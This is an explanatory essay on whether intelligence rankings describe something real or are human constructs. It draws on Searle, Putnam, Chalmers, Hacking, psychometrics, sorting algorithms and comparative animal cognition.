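# Are intelligence rankings real or human constructs?

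## What does it mean to call a ranking real or a human construct?

An intelligence ranking orders people, animals or machines by how intelligent they are, or by how well they do on tasks that someone takes as a sign of intelligence. Psychologists have ranked people with IQ tests for over a century. Biologists compare species by memory or tool use, and AI developers publish tables that rank models by test score. People disagree about what, if anything, these rankings describe. Some philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers think that a ranking, and perhaps even the tasks behind it, exists only in the minds of the people who create it. Others think that intelligence is a real property that can be measured, much like height. Still others think that a ranking is worth having if it predicts something, whether or not it describes anything real.

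People on all sides use "real" and "construct" loosely, so it helps to take one plain claim apart first.

### What "A is more intelligent than B" relies on

Suppose a tester gives two systems, A and B, a hundred arithmetic problems and a hundred mazes. ("System" covers a person, an animal or a computer program.) A solves 90 of the problems and 60 of the mazes. B solves 70 of the problems and 76 of the mazes. The tester averages the results, gets 75 for A and 73 for B, and announces that A is more intelligent than B.

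The announcement relies on the tester's choice of tasks, which included arithmetic and mazes but not singing or finding food. It also relies on a rule for success, which decides, for example, whether a right answer counts if it takes an hour, or whether a system has solved a maze if it climbs over the wall. Strictly, a task is a set of situations together with such a rule, so the tester can keep the same hundred mazes, change the rule, and get different results.

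The aggregation rule then turns results on several tasks into one score or ranking. Here the tester weighted the two tasks equally. If mazes count double, A gets 70 and B gets 74, so the order flips, although neither system's results on the tasks have changed.

Finally, there may be an underlying trait. The claim that A has the higher average requires only an aggregation rule. But most people who say A is "more intelligent" mean that A has more of some quality that explains its scores and would also show up on new problems. In statistics, a latent variable is an unobserved quantity posited in a model to account for observed scores.

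Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), point out that psychologists routinely treat a weighted sum of test scores as an estimate of a latent variable. The sum exists as soon as someone adds up the scores, but it may not estimate anything. They ask whether the variable stands for a real entity or is "a useful fiction, constructed by the human mind". They take the realist view, arguing that latent variable modelling is hard to justify unless the modeller takes the variable to exist.

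They also limit what that realism implies. A model might give people at John's level of intelligence a 70 per cent chance of answering "2 + 2" correctly. This could mean that John himself would get it right seven times in ten, or that 70 per cent of the people at his level would always get it right and the rest never would. The standard model is compatible with both, and no one can test which is true, because that would require wiping John's memory between attempts. So a trait might be a real dimension on which people differ without being a mechanism inside any one of them.

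A common trait is only one way to account for a set of related scores. Fried, presenting the 2017 paper *What are psychological constructs?*, shows three diagrams. In one, a latent variable causes all the scores. In another, the researcher builds the variable from the scores. In the third, there is no latent variable, and the measured items cause one another over time.

A person can consistently call one part of a ranking real and another a construct, so "Are rankings real?" has no single answer until we specify which part we mean. A teacher may firmly believe that arithmetical ability is real but regard the average of arithmetic and maze results as just a way to summarize the scores. A psychologist may think the choice of test items is fairly arbitrary and choose the weights for convenience, yet still believe that all the items measure a real trait. Someone who thinks the trait is a myth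 can still accept as fact that A gave 90 correct answers.

### Money, kilometres and opinions

In *Social Ontology*, the philosopher John Searle (2006) drew a distinction that explains how a ranking can be objectively true even though people made it up.

Searle divides features of the world into observer-independent ones, such as mass, photosynthesis and tectonic plates, and observer-relative ones, such as money, property and citizenship. His rough test is whether the feature could have existed if there had never been any conscious agents. A twenty-dollar bill is money only because people treat it that way, not because of anything in its physics or chemistry.

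That distinction concerns how a thing exists. Searle uses a separate term, epistemic objectivity, for whether a statement is true or false regardless of anyone's opinion. Anyone can check that Rembrandt was born in 1606, but whether he was a better painter than Rubens is a matter of opinion. Searle also gives the example of a baseball game that the Giants won 3–2. Baseball exists only because people keep up its rules, yet a fan who believes that the Giants lost is mistaken. In Searle's words, "epistemic objectivity does not require ontological objectivity". Ian Hacking (1999), in *The Social Construction of What?*, makes the same point with rent. Rent wouldn't exist without human institutions, but a tenant who owes $850 on the first of the month knows that the sum is not up to him.

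Kilometres also depend on people, but less than prices do. People create both a price and the currency it is stated in. They chose the length of the kilometre and could have chosen another, but the road between two towns was just as long before they chose it.

"A is more intelligent than B" might be like a claim about distance, where the quantity already exists and people choose only the scale. It might be like a baseball score, which exists because people adopted rules but which a fan can still get wrong. Or it might be like a preference for Rembrandt over Rubens. "A solved more arithmetic problems than B under these rules" is at least as solid as a baseball score. People disagree about which of the three "more intelligent" resembles, and showing that people wrote the test does not settle the disagreement.

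Something is mind-dependent if it exists only because someone thinks, describes or intends something. For rankings, the kind of mind-dependence that matters is dependence on the ranker. Intelligence can look mind-dependent by definition, since it presumably belongs to things with minds, or with something like minds. But a capacity could exist only in thinking creatures and still not depend on whoever ranks them. Pain, for example, exists only in a creature that feels it, but an onlooker's opinion doesn't make it hurt. Searle likewise counts people's attitudes as observer-independent even though they exist only in people's heads.

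Searle considers all functions observer-relative. He argues that a function is a cause that serves a purpose and that purposes come from agents, though he concedes that many people disagree. Endicott reports in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* that Searle has also argued that the syntax of a computation exists only relative to an observer. If Searle is right about functions, the rule for success in a task also seems observer-relative, since "success" implies a purpose.

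### Realists, pluralists, anti-realists and instrumentalists

Intelligence realism is the view that intelligence is a single capacity that exists whether or not anyone measures it, and that systems can be ranked by it. Intelligence pluralism is the view that intelligence is many capacities, each specific to its context, with no common measure. Both labels come from *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025). In their account, realists make three claims and pluralists deny each one.

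| Kind of claim | Realists | Pluralists |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological (what exists) | One universal computational process constitutes intelligence in every system. | Intelligence consists of several processes with no common measure. |
| Epistemological (what people can know) | Scientists can discover the universal process. | Scientists can understand each process only within its ecological and evolutionary setting, because the setting is part of what the process is. |
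| Methodological (what people can compare) | People can meaningfully rank systems by how closely they approximate the universal process. | Comparing the "intelligence" of different systems is impossible or meaningless, because there is no universal standard. |

Oldenburg and colleagues add that realists need there to be a best possible way of turning computing resources into performance, but they need not rank all systems on a single scale. Different systems might be best under different limits on those resources.

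Pluralists and realists disagree about what desert ants show. A desert ant finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping track of the distance and direction it has travelled. The method would fail badly in a forest, where navigation depends on landmarks. Pluralists infer that no method is best everywhere and that each suits particular places. Realists answer that ants and humans have different solutions to the same abstract problem of planning a path under uncertainty. Pluralists then deny that the problem is the same. On their view, "path planning" is a description that an analyst applies to the behaviour afterwards, and the ant is only following chemical gradients that happened to work for its ancestors. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because an ant that computes a route home from distance and direction, as Oldenburg and colleagues themselves describe it, looks much more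 like it is solving a problem than an ant that follows a scent.

Pluralism also has an awkward consequence, which the same authors accept. If every strategy that keeps a species alive counts as intelligent in its own niche, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes one from another. They suggest that pluralists would do better to compare other properties, such as how dangerous one system is to other agents.

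Few researchers need to hold only one of these views. Someone might believe that intelligence is a universal process but still test each domain separately because no universal measure is feasible yet. Someone else might accept the phrase "more intelligent at this task" but reject "more intelligent" without qualification.

Oldenburg and colleagues use "realism" to mean both that intelligence is real and that it is one thing. In a footnote, they grant that the two claims are separable, and explain that they join them because people in AI research who talk of a universal algorithm for intelligence typically presuppose that it is real. But a pluralist can also be fully realist, believing that an ant's navigation, a crow's memory for its food stores and a child's arithmetic are all real capacities and that nothing measures all three.

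Anti-realism about rankings, unlike pluralism, holds that rankings of intelligence or performance do not exist outside the minds that make them. A pluralist objects to ranking an ant against a human being. An anti-realist holds that even when two ants run the same maze, an observer adds the ordering to what each ant did. An anti-realist can follow Searle and say that the ordering is observer-relative but still true, like a baseball score, or can go further and treat it as mere opinion.

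Instrumentalism is the view that people should judge a measure by its usefulness, chiefly for prediction, rather than by whether it names something real. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) give the standard example in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, though they do not present the view as their own. An employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. A score's predictive validity is how well it forecasts such outcomes, and a psychologist can compute it without any theory of what the test measures. An instrumentalist can therefore be a realist, an anti-realist, or neutral between the two.

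This makes it hard to infer people's philosophy from their methods, as Oldenburg and colleagues do because few AI researchers state a position. They treat pooling scores across domains as a sign of realism, but a researcher could pool scores only because the pooled figure predicts well, without being a realist. The general factor in human test scores is ambiguous in the same way, since some psychologists treat it as a real capacity and others as a convenient summary.

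### Two meanings of "construct"

Psychologists and sociologists both use the word "construct", and a good deal of argument comes from mixing up what they mean by it.

In psychology, a construct is a theoretical variable, which Cronbach and Meehl define as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. A psychologist can use the test to predict sweating without deciding what it measures. But if the psychologist claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, someone else can suggest that it measures academic ambition instead, and the psychologist then needs more evidence. In the example, the scores also correlate 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or career aims, which fits anxiety and counts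 against ambition. Psychologists judge the construct by all such evidence taken together.

This usage does not imply that a construct is unreal. Cronbach and Meehl draw a comparison with the history of temperature. People began with objects that felt hot or cold. They found that a column of mercury roughly tracked the feeling, that different observers agreed better about the mercury, and that melting points and gas pressures followed more regular patterns when they used it to measure temperature. Then physicists explained the whole pattern by the motion of particles. By that stage the sense of touch, the original standard, hardly mattered. The Binet intelligence scale followed a similar course at first. Psychologists valued it because children's scores agreed with teachers' judgements, and later they trusted a score of 135 even when three teachers called the child stupid. But the account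 of the Binet scale includes no theory like the physicists' one about particles. A realist will say that such a theory is still to come, while a sceptic will say that its absence is the main reason to doubt that the scale measures something real.

The word "construct" also has a more cautious origin, which Hacking traces to Bertrand Russell's "logical constructions". He gives IQ and the general factor as familiar examples of psychological constructs. Russell's method was to replace sentences about a doubtful entity with equivalent sentences that do not mention it. For example, "The average household has 2.4 members" can be restated as a number of people divided by a number of households, without assuming that an average household exists. A's score of 75 can likewise be restated in terms of 90 arithmetic problems and 60 mazes, but the trait cannot, because Cronbach and Meehl want constructs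 to be "evidenced by performance but distinct from it". So even within psychology, the word can mean a computed figure or a hidden attribute.

For sociologists, a construct is a product of social practice. In Hacking's analysis, people who call something a construct claim at least that it need not have existed, or need not be as it is. Many add that it is bad and that everyone would be better off without it, but neither follows from the first claim. Hacking also notes that the claim is worth making only about something people take for granted as inevitable. A book on the social construction of the Federal Reserve would be silly, because everyone knows that people set it up.

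This is why his title is a question. His test case is a book on the social construction of women refugees. No one needs a theory to see that the women are in flight because of social events. The author means that people constructed the classification "woman refugee", through laws, courts and immigration offices. The classification then affects the women, who must learn to fit it if they want to stay. Calling it constructed does not make their situation any less real. Hacking's essay *Taking Bad Arguments Seriously* (1997) describes critics who make a similar distinction when they call schizophrenia socially constructed. They do not deny that patients are in a terrible state, and claim only that psychiatry and society shape how the symptoms are organised and expressed.

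The claim that intelligence rankings are human constructs can mean several things, some much stronger than others. People obviously compile the lists. It is nearly as obvious that they choose the weights, as the flip between A and B shows. It is more contentious to say that the idea of a single scale of intelligence is a historical accident that people now mistake for a fact of nature, and more contentious still to say that no trait lies behind the scores. The most sweeping claim is that even the tasks, such as mazes and arithmetic, depend on human description, so that a system can succeed or fail at solving a maze only if someone describes what it is doing as solving a maze.

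## Do tasks such as sorting exist apart from the minds that describe them?

When a computer sorts a list of names, voltages in its circuits cause other voltages to rise or fall, but the circuits contain no names or alphabetical order. An anti-realist about tasks argues that the machine isn't sorting anything until someone takes one pattern of voltages to stand for "Adams" and another for "Baker". If so, a ranking of computers by how well they sort describes their users' interpretations as much as it describes the computers.

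### Searle's wall

The best-known version of this argument comes from Searle's 1990 lecture *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, reprinted almost word for word in his book *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He starts from Alan Turing's definition of computation, in which a machine rewrites 0s and 1s on a tape according to a program. A real computer contains no 0s or 1s, only something that people can treat as 0s and 1s. This could be voltages, water in pipes or even, in an example from the philosopher Ned Block, cats that strain at their leashes and pull gates open. Searle argues that a thing is a computer because someone has assigned symbols to its states. Physics contains no symbols, so "Computational states are not discovered within the physics, they are assigned to the physics." Carburettors can also be made of different materials, but a thing is a carburettor because of the physical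 effect it produces.

Searle illustrates this with the wall behind him. So many molecules are moving in it that some pattern of their movements has the same structure as WordStar, a word processor of the time. On the textbook definition, the wall is running WordStar. Searle thinks a tighter definition could probably exclude the wall, for instance by requiring each state to cause the next. But he doesn't think this would make computation a natural fact, because a pattern would still count as computation only under someone's interpretation. Similarly, explorers might find natural objects shaped like chairs, but these would function as chairs only if someone regarded them or used them as chairs.

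Searle makes an exception for people. Someone who does long division on paper consciously follows the steps, and Searle accepts that the rules then actually explain the person's behaviour. For Searle, a machine only behaves as if it were following rules. So if a child and a calculator do the same division, the child is dividing regardless of any observer, while the calculator is dividing only relative to its users. On this view, a ranking that puts the calculator above the child compares something the child does with something people attribute to the calculator.

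In 2014 Searle used the same distinction in a review of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. A summary of the review, COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)*, gives his example of a computer that adds 2 and 2 and outputs 4, a result with no significance until a human interprets it. Searle concluded that such machines will not rise up and kill us of their own accord, because they literally have no intelligence, motivation or agency. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, replied that Searle has this backwards, because the danger lies in what the machines do and whether they are conscious is irrelevant.

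Hibbard doesn't discuss whether computation is observer-relative, so he doesn't answer Searle's 1990 argument. But his reply highlights a kind of task that the argument hardly applies to. Searle grants that computers can fly aircraft and drive cars. Whether an aircraft lands intact doesn't depend on how anyone labels the voltages in its autopilot. Landing is more like what a carburettor does than like running WordStar, because people define it by a physical effect, even if they also decide what counts as a good landing. Searle's argument applies mainly to tasks whose inputs and outputs are symbols, such as doing sums or sorting names.

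### Putnam's rock

Searle only sketches the case of the wall. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a very simple program with a list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996) sets out the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* and then tries to refute it.

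A rock can be described as running an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly. From 12:00 to 12:07 it therefore passes through seven different ranges of states, one per minute, which we can label s1 to s7. If we define "a" as being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and "b" as being in s2, s4 or s6, then the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, matching the automaton's alternation between A and B. Similar definitions work for any other automaton that takes no input.

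A rock can also be described as sorting a list. We could label its state in the first minute 3, 1, 2, its state in the second 1, 3, 2, and its state in the third 1, 2, 3. Under these labels, the rock has put three numbers in order by the same steps that a real sorting program might take.

Chalmers objects that the labels cover only the states the rock actually went through. He argues that a system implements a program only if it would also have made the right moves in other circumstances. If the rock had been slightly warmer at 12:01, it might have gone into a state that has no label. The question of what the rock would have done with the list 2, 3, 1 has no answer, because nothing in the rock corresponds to that list. Putnam has matched the rock to one run of the program, known as a trace, but he needed to match it to the whole program.

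Chalmers then repairs Putnam's argument as far as he can. He supposes that the rock contains a "clock", a part that goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a "dial", a part that stays in whatever position someone puts it. Each dial position can then stand for a different starting point, and the rock satisfies all the conditions for implementing any automaton without inputs. Chalmers accepts this result and thinks it shows that such automata are too simple to be interesting, since from any starting point they can follow only one sequence of states.

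Putnam himself makes a weaker claim about programs that take inputs and give outputs. He says only that any object with the right outputs for its inputs implements every automaton that would give the same outputs for those inputs. He admits that people can't label inputs and outputs however they like, although he thinks the limits depend partly on their purposes.

That is still a strange result. Chalmers imagines one machine that outputs 0 for every number it receives, and another that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine has a dial and records its inputs, it meets the conditions for implementing the second. To fix this, he describes programs whose states have several components, and requires a separate region of the machine for each component, with the regions affecting one another in the right way. A machine can still fake this by copying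 its entire state into every component at every step. But with three components it would triple in size each time, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger. Chalmers concedes that these fakes are logically possible and that his definition needs a further condition to exclude them.

The concession about outputs matters more for rankings than the remedy does, because a tester who ranks two machines by how many lists they sort correctly looks only at outputs. Putnam's proof doesn't show that a rock produces the right outputs. It casts doubt on claims about what happens inside a machine, such as which sorting method it uses.

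In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Mark Bishop rejects Chalmers's appeal to what would have happened, and defends only the weaker claim that every open physical system implements the trace of a program over a limited time. His objection has some force as an argument about consciousness, because it is hard to see how states that a brain never enters could affect what it feels now. Ability is different, because whether a machine can sort depends on what it would do with lists it hasn't been given yet, and a trace covers only the list it had.

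### Who decided that a high voltage means 1?

Chalmers concludes that whether a system implements a given program is an objective question. A system may implement several programs at once, and an observer can choose which to mention but can't make a false description true. Searle could accept almost all of this and still ask what makes the system's physical states count as symbols.

Endicott replies that Searle uses "intrinsic" in three senses. Sometimes he means that lower-level physical facts determine a property, sometimes that it can be defined in physical terms, and most often that it is real. A property can be real without having a physical definition, so Searle can't show that computation is unreal just by showing that physicists have no definition of it. Endicott also distinguishes being able to implement a program from actually implementing it. The wall may have states that match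 many programs, but to run one of them it would need a stored program that acts causally on the rest of the device. He concludes that realists about computation need not worry until Searle supports his premises better.

Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, thinks that Endicott has missed Searle's best point, though he thinks Searle overstates it. The designers of a digital computer must decide that a high voltage counts as 1 and a low voltage as 0, and they could just as well have decided the reverse. The properties that physicists and biologists find in nature don't depend on such decisions. But these assignments depend on what people decided in the past, not on what anyone thinks now. Preston compares the designers' decision to a central bank's past decision that certain pieces of paper are money.

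Suppose a device receives three-digit binary numbers and puts out 001, 011, 110, which are 1, 3 and 6 in ascending order. If its designers reverse the labels, so that a high voltage counts as 0 instead of 1, the same voltages read 110, 100, 001, which are 6, 4 and 1 in descending order. Nothing in the circuits makes the device an ascending sorter rather than a descending one; that depends on which labels the designers choose. But if someone assigned numbers to the voltage patterns at random, the output would usually be a jumble, and under that labelling the device wouldn't be a sorter. The designers could choose freely between the first two labellings because both fit a structure the circuits already had.

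### Sorting a thousand numbers

A list is in order only relative to a rule for comparing two items. By size, 9 comes before 10 and 10 before 100. By the dictionary rule, which compares one character at a time, the order is 10, 100, 9. People invented both rules and can use either, but whether a list satisfies the rule they choose isn't up to them.

The same is true of how much work it takes to put a list in order. Insertion sort is the method that many people use for a hand of cards. It takes the items one at a time and compares each with the items already in place, starting from the end, until it finds where the new one belongs. If 1,000 items are already in order, every item after the first needs only one comparison, which makes 999. If they are in reverse order, the second item needs one comparison, the third needs two, and the last needs 999:

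1 + 2 + … + 999 = (999 × 1,000) / 2 = 499,500

Merge sort repeatedly halves the list until only single items remain, then merges them into longer and longer ordered lists. To merge two ordered lists, it compares the items at the front of each, takes the one that should come first, and repeats. Merging two lists with m items in total takes at most m − 1 comparisons. For n items and k rounds of merging, the total is at most nk − 2ᵏ + 1. With 1,000 items and ten rounds, the maximum is 10,000 − 1,024 + 1 = 8,977 comparisons.

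Merge sort also needs at least 4,932 comparisons on any list of that length. So insertion sort needs about a fifth as many comparisons as merge sort on the list already in order, but more than 55 times as many on the reversed list. The ranking of the two methods depends on the input, and which is better overall depends on how much weight someone gives to each kind of list.

There is also a limit that no sorting method can beat if it only compares pairs of items. Three different items can start out in six orders. Each comparison has two results, so two comparisons can distinguish at most four orders, and any method will sometimes need a third. A thousand items can start out in 1,000! orders (1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1), and k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ of them. The base-2 logarithm of 1,000! is about 8,529.4, so no comparison method can guarantee to finish in fewer than 8,530 comparisons.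 Insertion sort doesn't break this limit, because it finishes in 999 comparisons only on favourable lists.

| Claim | What people choose | What they do not choose |
|---|---|---|
| "This list is in order." | The comparison rule | Whether the list satisfies it |
| "Insertion sort needs 999 comparisons here." | The method, and counting comparisons rather than seconds or memory | The count |
| "Merge sort is better." | The measure of cost and the lists that matter | The result on each list |
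| "No comparison method can guarantee fewer than 8,530." | Restricting the claim to methods that compare pairs | The limit, even for methods that nobody has invented |

A programmer cannot guarantee to sort 1,000 items in 8,000 comparisons, however she describes what she is doing. An anti-realist can object that comparisons and numbers belong to human descriptions, so everything in the right-hand column does too. But choosing to measure something else would not make her program succeed by the old measure. People chose to count comparisons, as they chose to measure distance in kilometres, but they had to find out how many comparisons a sort needs.

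### Rivers, hearts and genes

Rivers sorted sediment long before there were people. As a current slows, it drops gravel first, then sand, then silt, so grains of similar size end up together. Geologists call such a deposit "well sorted". No one assigns symbols to the grains, and the gravel would lie upstream of the silt even if no one ever looked.

When a river sorts sediment, the grains have sizes and positions, so the ordering is there. It is less clear that the river is performing a task, because it seems to have no way to get the ordering wrong. If a flood mixes the gravel and silt, the river hasn't made a mistake. A company that wanted clean gravel might say that the flood spoiled the sorting, but the company has supplied the rule for success. The river also doesn't sort strictly by size, because a small, dense grain can sink as fast as a larger, lighter one. "By size" is a human summary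 that leaves out density and shape.

Living things are a harder case for the anti-realist. Searle accepts in his lecture that the heart pumps blood, as a fact that doesn't depend on an observer. He objects only to the further claim that pumping is what the heart is for. Preston replies that organs have functional properties whether or not physicists can define them, and that his heart doesn't need anyone to treat it as a pump. A heart can also fail, and its owner dies whatever anyone thinks. That looks much more like a rule for success that exists in nature than anything in the river does, though Searle would say the rule comes from our preference for staying alive.

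Cells even have something like an arbitrary code. White points out in *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation* that cells process DNA in groups of three bases, and that nothing about a particular group requires it to stand for a particular amino acid. The scheme arose by accident, but there were good reasons for it to persist, since shared machinery makes viable genetic variants easier to produce. This is awkward for Searle, because nobody assigned the amino acids to the groups. Preston could still say that calling this computation stretches a word for human devices to cover something similar.

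White also explains why a fact can depend on a description without depending on an observer. He borrows Aristotle's example of a doctor who builds a house. The doctor builds it as a housebuilder, not as a doctor. We need the right description to explain what happened, but our choice of description didn't build the house. Physicists likewise choose to describe an ice cube by its temperature and volume rather than by its separate molecules, but the ice melts whichever description they use.

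### Do desert ants plan paths?

Realists and pluralists about intelligence disagree about whether a desert ant heading home is doing the same task as a person planning a route. According to Oldenburg and colleagues, the dispute is over whether path planning is a natural kind, meaning a problem that exists independently of any particular agent and that researchers can discover. Pluralists see path planning as a label that analysts apply. They argue that different agents in different surroundings face different problems, so there is no shared task on which to rank them.

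Pluralists also point out that the ant's method suits a desert but not a forest. They argue that either there is no best method, or the best method depends on the place and so isn't universal. Realists can answer that a single standard, "the best route given the terrain and what the traveller knows", picks out different routes in different places. Pluralists respond that this assumes deserts and forests have enough in common for one standard to cover both, which they deny. They don't object to mathematical models of ants or of people, only to the claim that a single framework unites the models.

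Experiments can test part of this question. Suppose a researcher picks up an ant as it sets off for home and puts it down fifty metres to one side. If the ant navigates by keeping a running record of distance and direction, it should walk parallel to its original route and miss the nest by about fifty metres. If it follows a scent trail, it should behave differently, because it is no longer on the trail. The result doesn't depend on what the researcher calls the ant's behaviour. Chalmers uses this kind of "what if" to distinguish a real implementation of a computation from a rock that has merely been labelled as one.

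The standard of success is harder to settle, but the pluralists are too quick to say that it comes only from the analyst. Colonies whose foragers got lost would have collected less food and left fewer descendants, even with nobody there to judge them. Getting home is therefore plausibly something that ants can succeed or fail at without us. The case is weaker for "optimal path planning under uncertainty", since an ant can get home well enough without taking the best possible path.

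Whether the ant and the person are doing the same task depends on how finely someone describes it. Both are getting home, but only the ant, or a person without a map or landmarks, does so by keeping a running record of distance and direction. Both descriptions can be true at once, and biology doesn't determine which we should use to compare the two. Someone who ranks ants and hikers by how reliably they get home has chosen the broader description, but still has to count how many of each arrive.

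## Does intelligence exist only relative to an observer?

In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Abigail Desmond and Michael Haslam argue that intelligence is a label people have applied to a jumble of separate traits, and that it exists only relative to human expectations. Counting how many ants and how many hikers get home doesn't show which are more intelligent, and they argue that no other fact about ants or hikers could. Searle reached a similar view of computation by analysing symbols, whereas Desmond and Haslam start from human evolution and the psychology of surprise.

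### How surprise makes things look intelligent

The traits that people now call intelligent arose at different times. By Desmond and Haslam's account, human ancestors were making sharp stone tools about 3.4 million years ago. *Homo erectus*, from 1.8 million years ago, could hunt and make hand-axes. Some kind of speech appeared between 2 million and 500,000 years ago, and writing came only within the last 10,000 years. Desmond and Haslam infer that no single quality underlies these traits. The traits occur together in modern humans because we inherited all of them.

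Noticing these traits in other people was also useful. An unarmed early human ancestor had no chance against a leopard, but she could learn from neighbours who had survived one. Whether they had sharpened a stick, dug a covered pit or shouted instructions to a friend in a tree, she only had to see that the solution worked and stay close to whoever had thought of it.

Desmond and Haslam think people detect such neighbours through surprise. The brain constantly predicts what will happen next and ignores whatever matches the prediction. When someone solves a problem in a way an observer didn't predict, the observer notices the mismatch and calls the solver intelligent.

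The same reaction misleads people about animals. California ground squirrels chew shed rattlesnake skin and rub it on their fur, which hides their scent from the snakes. People find this clever, but they think a squirrel is stupid when it freezes in front of a car. Yet freezing is also a fixed response that usually saves the squirrel, because its natural predators are sensitive to movement.

Once people understand how an animal or a machine does something, it no longer surprises them and they stop calling it intelligent. Ants seem brilliant until someone learns that they are responding to pheromones. Chess seemed to require intelligence until computers beat grandmasters at it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler described this pattern, known as the AI effect, by saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

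Desmond and Haslam compare intelligence to a rainbow. A rainbow appears only to someone with the sun behind her and water droplets at the right angle in front, and the bands she sees depend on human eyes and on where her culture divides blue from green. They also compare intelligence to beauty. Nobody can automate the shifting, personal standard by which each of us judges beauty, and they conclude that the search for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the broad abilities of a person, is misguided for the same reason. They want researchers to ask instead how each animal or machine came to do what it does, without comparing them on a human scale.

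### Does anything correspond to the label?

The word "intelligent" may still refer to something real, even if all of this is right about how people come to use it. People's sense of heat also evolved because it was useful, and lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water, but the water still has a temperature.

The evolutionary part of the argument counts against the conclusion. If admiring the right neighbours kept people alive, that admiration must have depended on something about those neighbours, because copying someone who had escaped leopards only by luck would not have helped. The label should therefore correspond roughly to real differences in skill, at least among humans. It could still cover several skills rather than one. People could also have the same reaction to squirrels by mistake, but that would not be evidence against real differences in skill.

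Surprise also fits the everyday use of "intelligent" only loosely. A lottery win is surprising, but nobody calls it intelligent. We expect the world chess champion to beat an amateur and still call her intelligent when she does. Desmond and Haslam could reply that her individual moves surprise us, but then a strong player who foresees them should find her less intelligent than a beginner does. The strong player is probably the better judge of her intelligence.

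One of Desmond and Haslam's own examples fits a realist view. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* can plan a complicated route to their prey and follow it even after losing sight of the prey. Most people don't expect this of a spider. Desmond and Haslam point out that the discovery changed people's predictions but not what the spiders had been doing. So the ability to plan a route existed before anyone noticed it, and the observer adds, at most, the decision to count route planning as intelligence.

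The rainbow comparison is also weaker support than it looks. Two people standing apart see slightly different rainbows, so what they see depends on their viewpoint, but it doesn't depend on their opinions. A camera in the same place records the same arc, and someone facing the sun can't see a rainbow by expecting to. If intelligence is like that, people who adopt the same tasks and standards should get the same answer about who is more intelligent, and some of their answers will be wrong. Beauty allows much more disagreement. Desmond and Haslam use the two comparisons side by side, but only beauty supports the idea that intelligence is in the eye of the beholder.

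Desmond and Haslam have a better case when they say that intelligence isn't one thing. They mention phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought was in everything that burns. Chemists gave it up because oxygen explained burning better. For intelligence, the comparable evidence would be about whether different abilities go together. In people they do to some extent. Anyone who can hold a conversation can probably also plan dinner, and scores on different mental tests tend to correlate. Desmond and Haslam themselves say that tool use, impulse control and number skills develop together in children, but they reasonably warn against assuming the same elsewhere. A sea otter that uses tools, for example, may be unable to count.

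That warning suggests a different reading of the AI effect. People who play chess well tend to have other strong mental abilities, so before there were chess programs it was reasonable to treat chess skill as a sign of broad ability. Computers then showed that a system could play superb chess and do nothing else. People who stopped treating chess as a sign of intelligence had learned that chess skill doesn't require broad ability, and weren't necessarily changing their standards to exclude machines.

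Some people now argue for keeping the standard for general intelligence fixed. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises the argument of a group of academics that current language models already qualify as generally intelligent, partly because we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) supports a more cautious view, on which general intelligence means achieving many goals in many environments and can't be reduced to a single quantity. On that view, a system can make an odd mistake and still be generally intelligent, and a high IQ score doesn't prove that it has broad abilities. These disagreements about what performance shows would make little sense if AGI only meant "whatever still surprises us". Desmond and Haslam are right that nobody can build a machine to meet a standard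 that moves whenever a machine meets it, but a company can avoid this problem by listing the required tasks in advance.

### The ladder of species

Biologists had an older reason to distrust rankings of intelligence. Aristotle arranged living things on a scale from lower to higher, and some psychologists were still using a version of it in the 1960s. M. E. Bitterman, for example, compared how different animals learned. In one kind of problem, he repeatedly switched which of two choices earned food. Rats adapted faster as the switches continued, but the fish he tested didn't. Turtles behaved like rats when the choices differed in position and like fish when they differed in appearance. Pigeons behaved like fish on only one type of visual problem. He described the results in terms of ascending a "phyletic scale".

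William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell argued in 1969 that there is no single scale of intelligence on which to rank animals. Dewey (2007) explains their point with the sequence rat, cat, monkey, human. Cats did not descend from rats, or humans from chimpanzees. Living species are cousins that have been evolving separately for millions of years, so there is no reason to expect their minds to form a smooth progression, in which a slightly smarter rat would think like a cat and a smart monkey might think like a dull human.

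This is a good argument against inferring a ranking from the history of life, but it doesn't rule out ranking species by a trait they share. Cousins aren't each other's ancestors, but we can still rank them by height. Bitterman's results could likewise stand as a record of which species learned what, without any claim that turtles are evolving into rats. Greenberg's reply to Campbell and Hodos, *Anangenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, goes further and defends a modified scale in which species represent different levels of complexity. Such a scale would support a ranking of intelligence only with independent evidence that more complex animals perform better.

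Kevin Kelly, who writes the technology blog The Technium, applies the objection to machines in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a gorilla, an octopus, a parrot and a squirrel, and says no scientific evidence supports any such order. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is less intelligent in other ways. A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. Kelly concludes that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Like the AI researcher Yann LeCun, he also denies that people have general-purpose minds.

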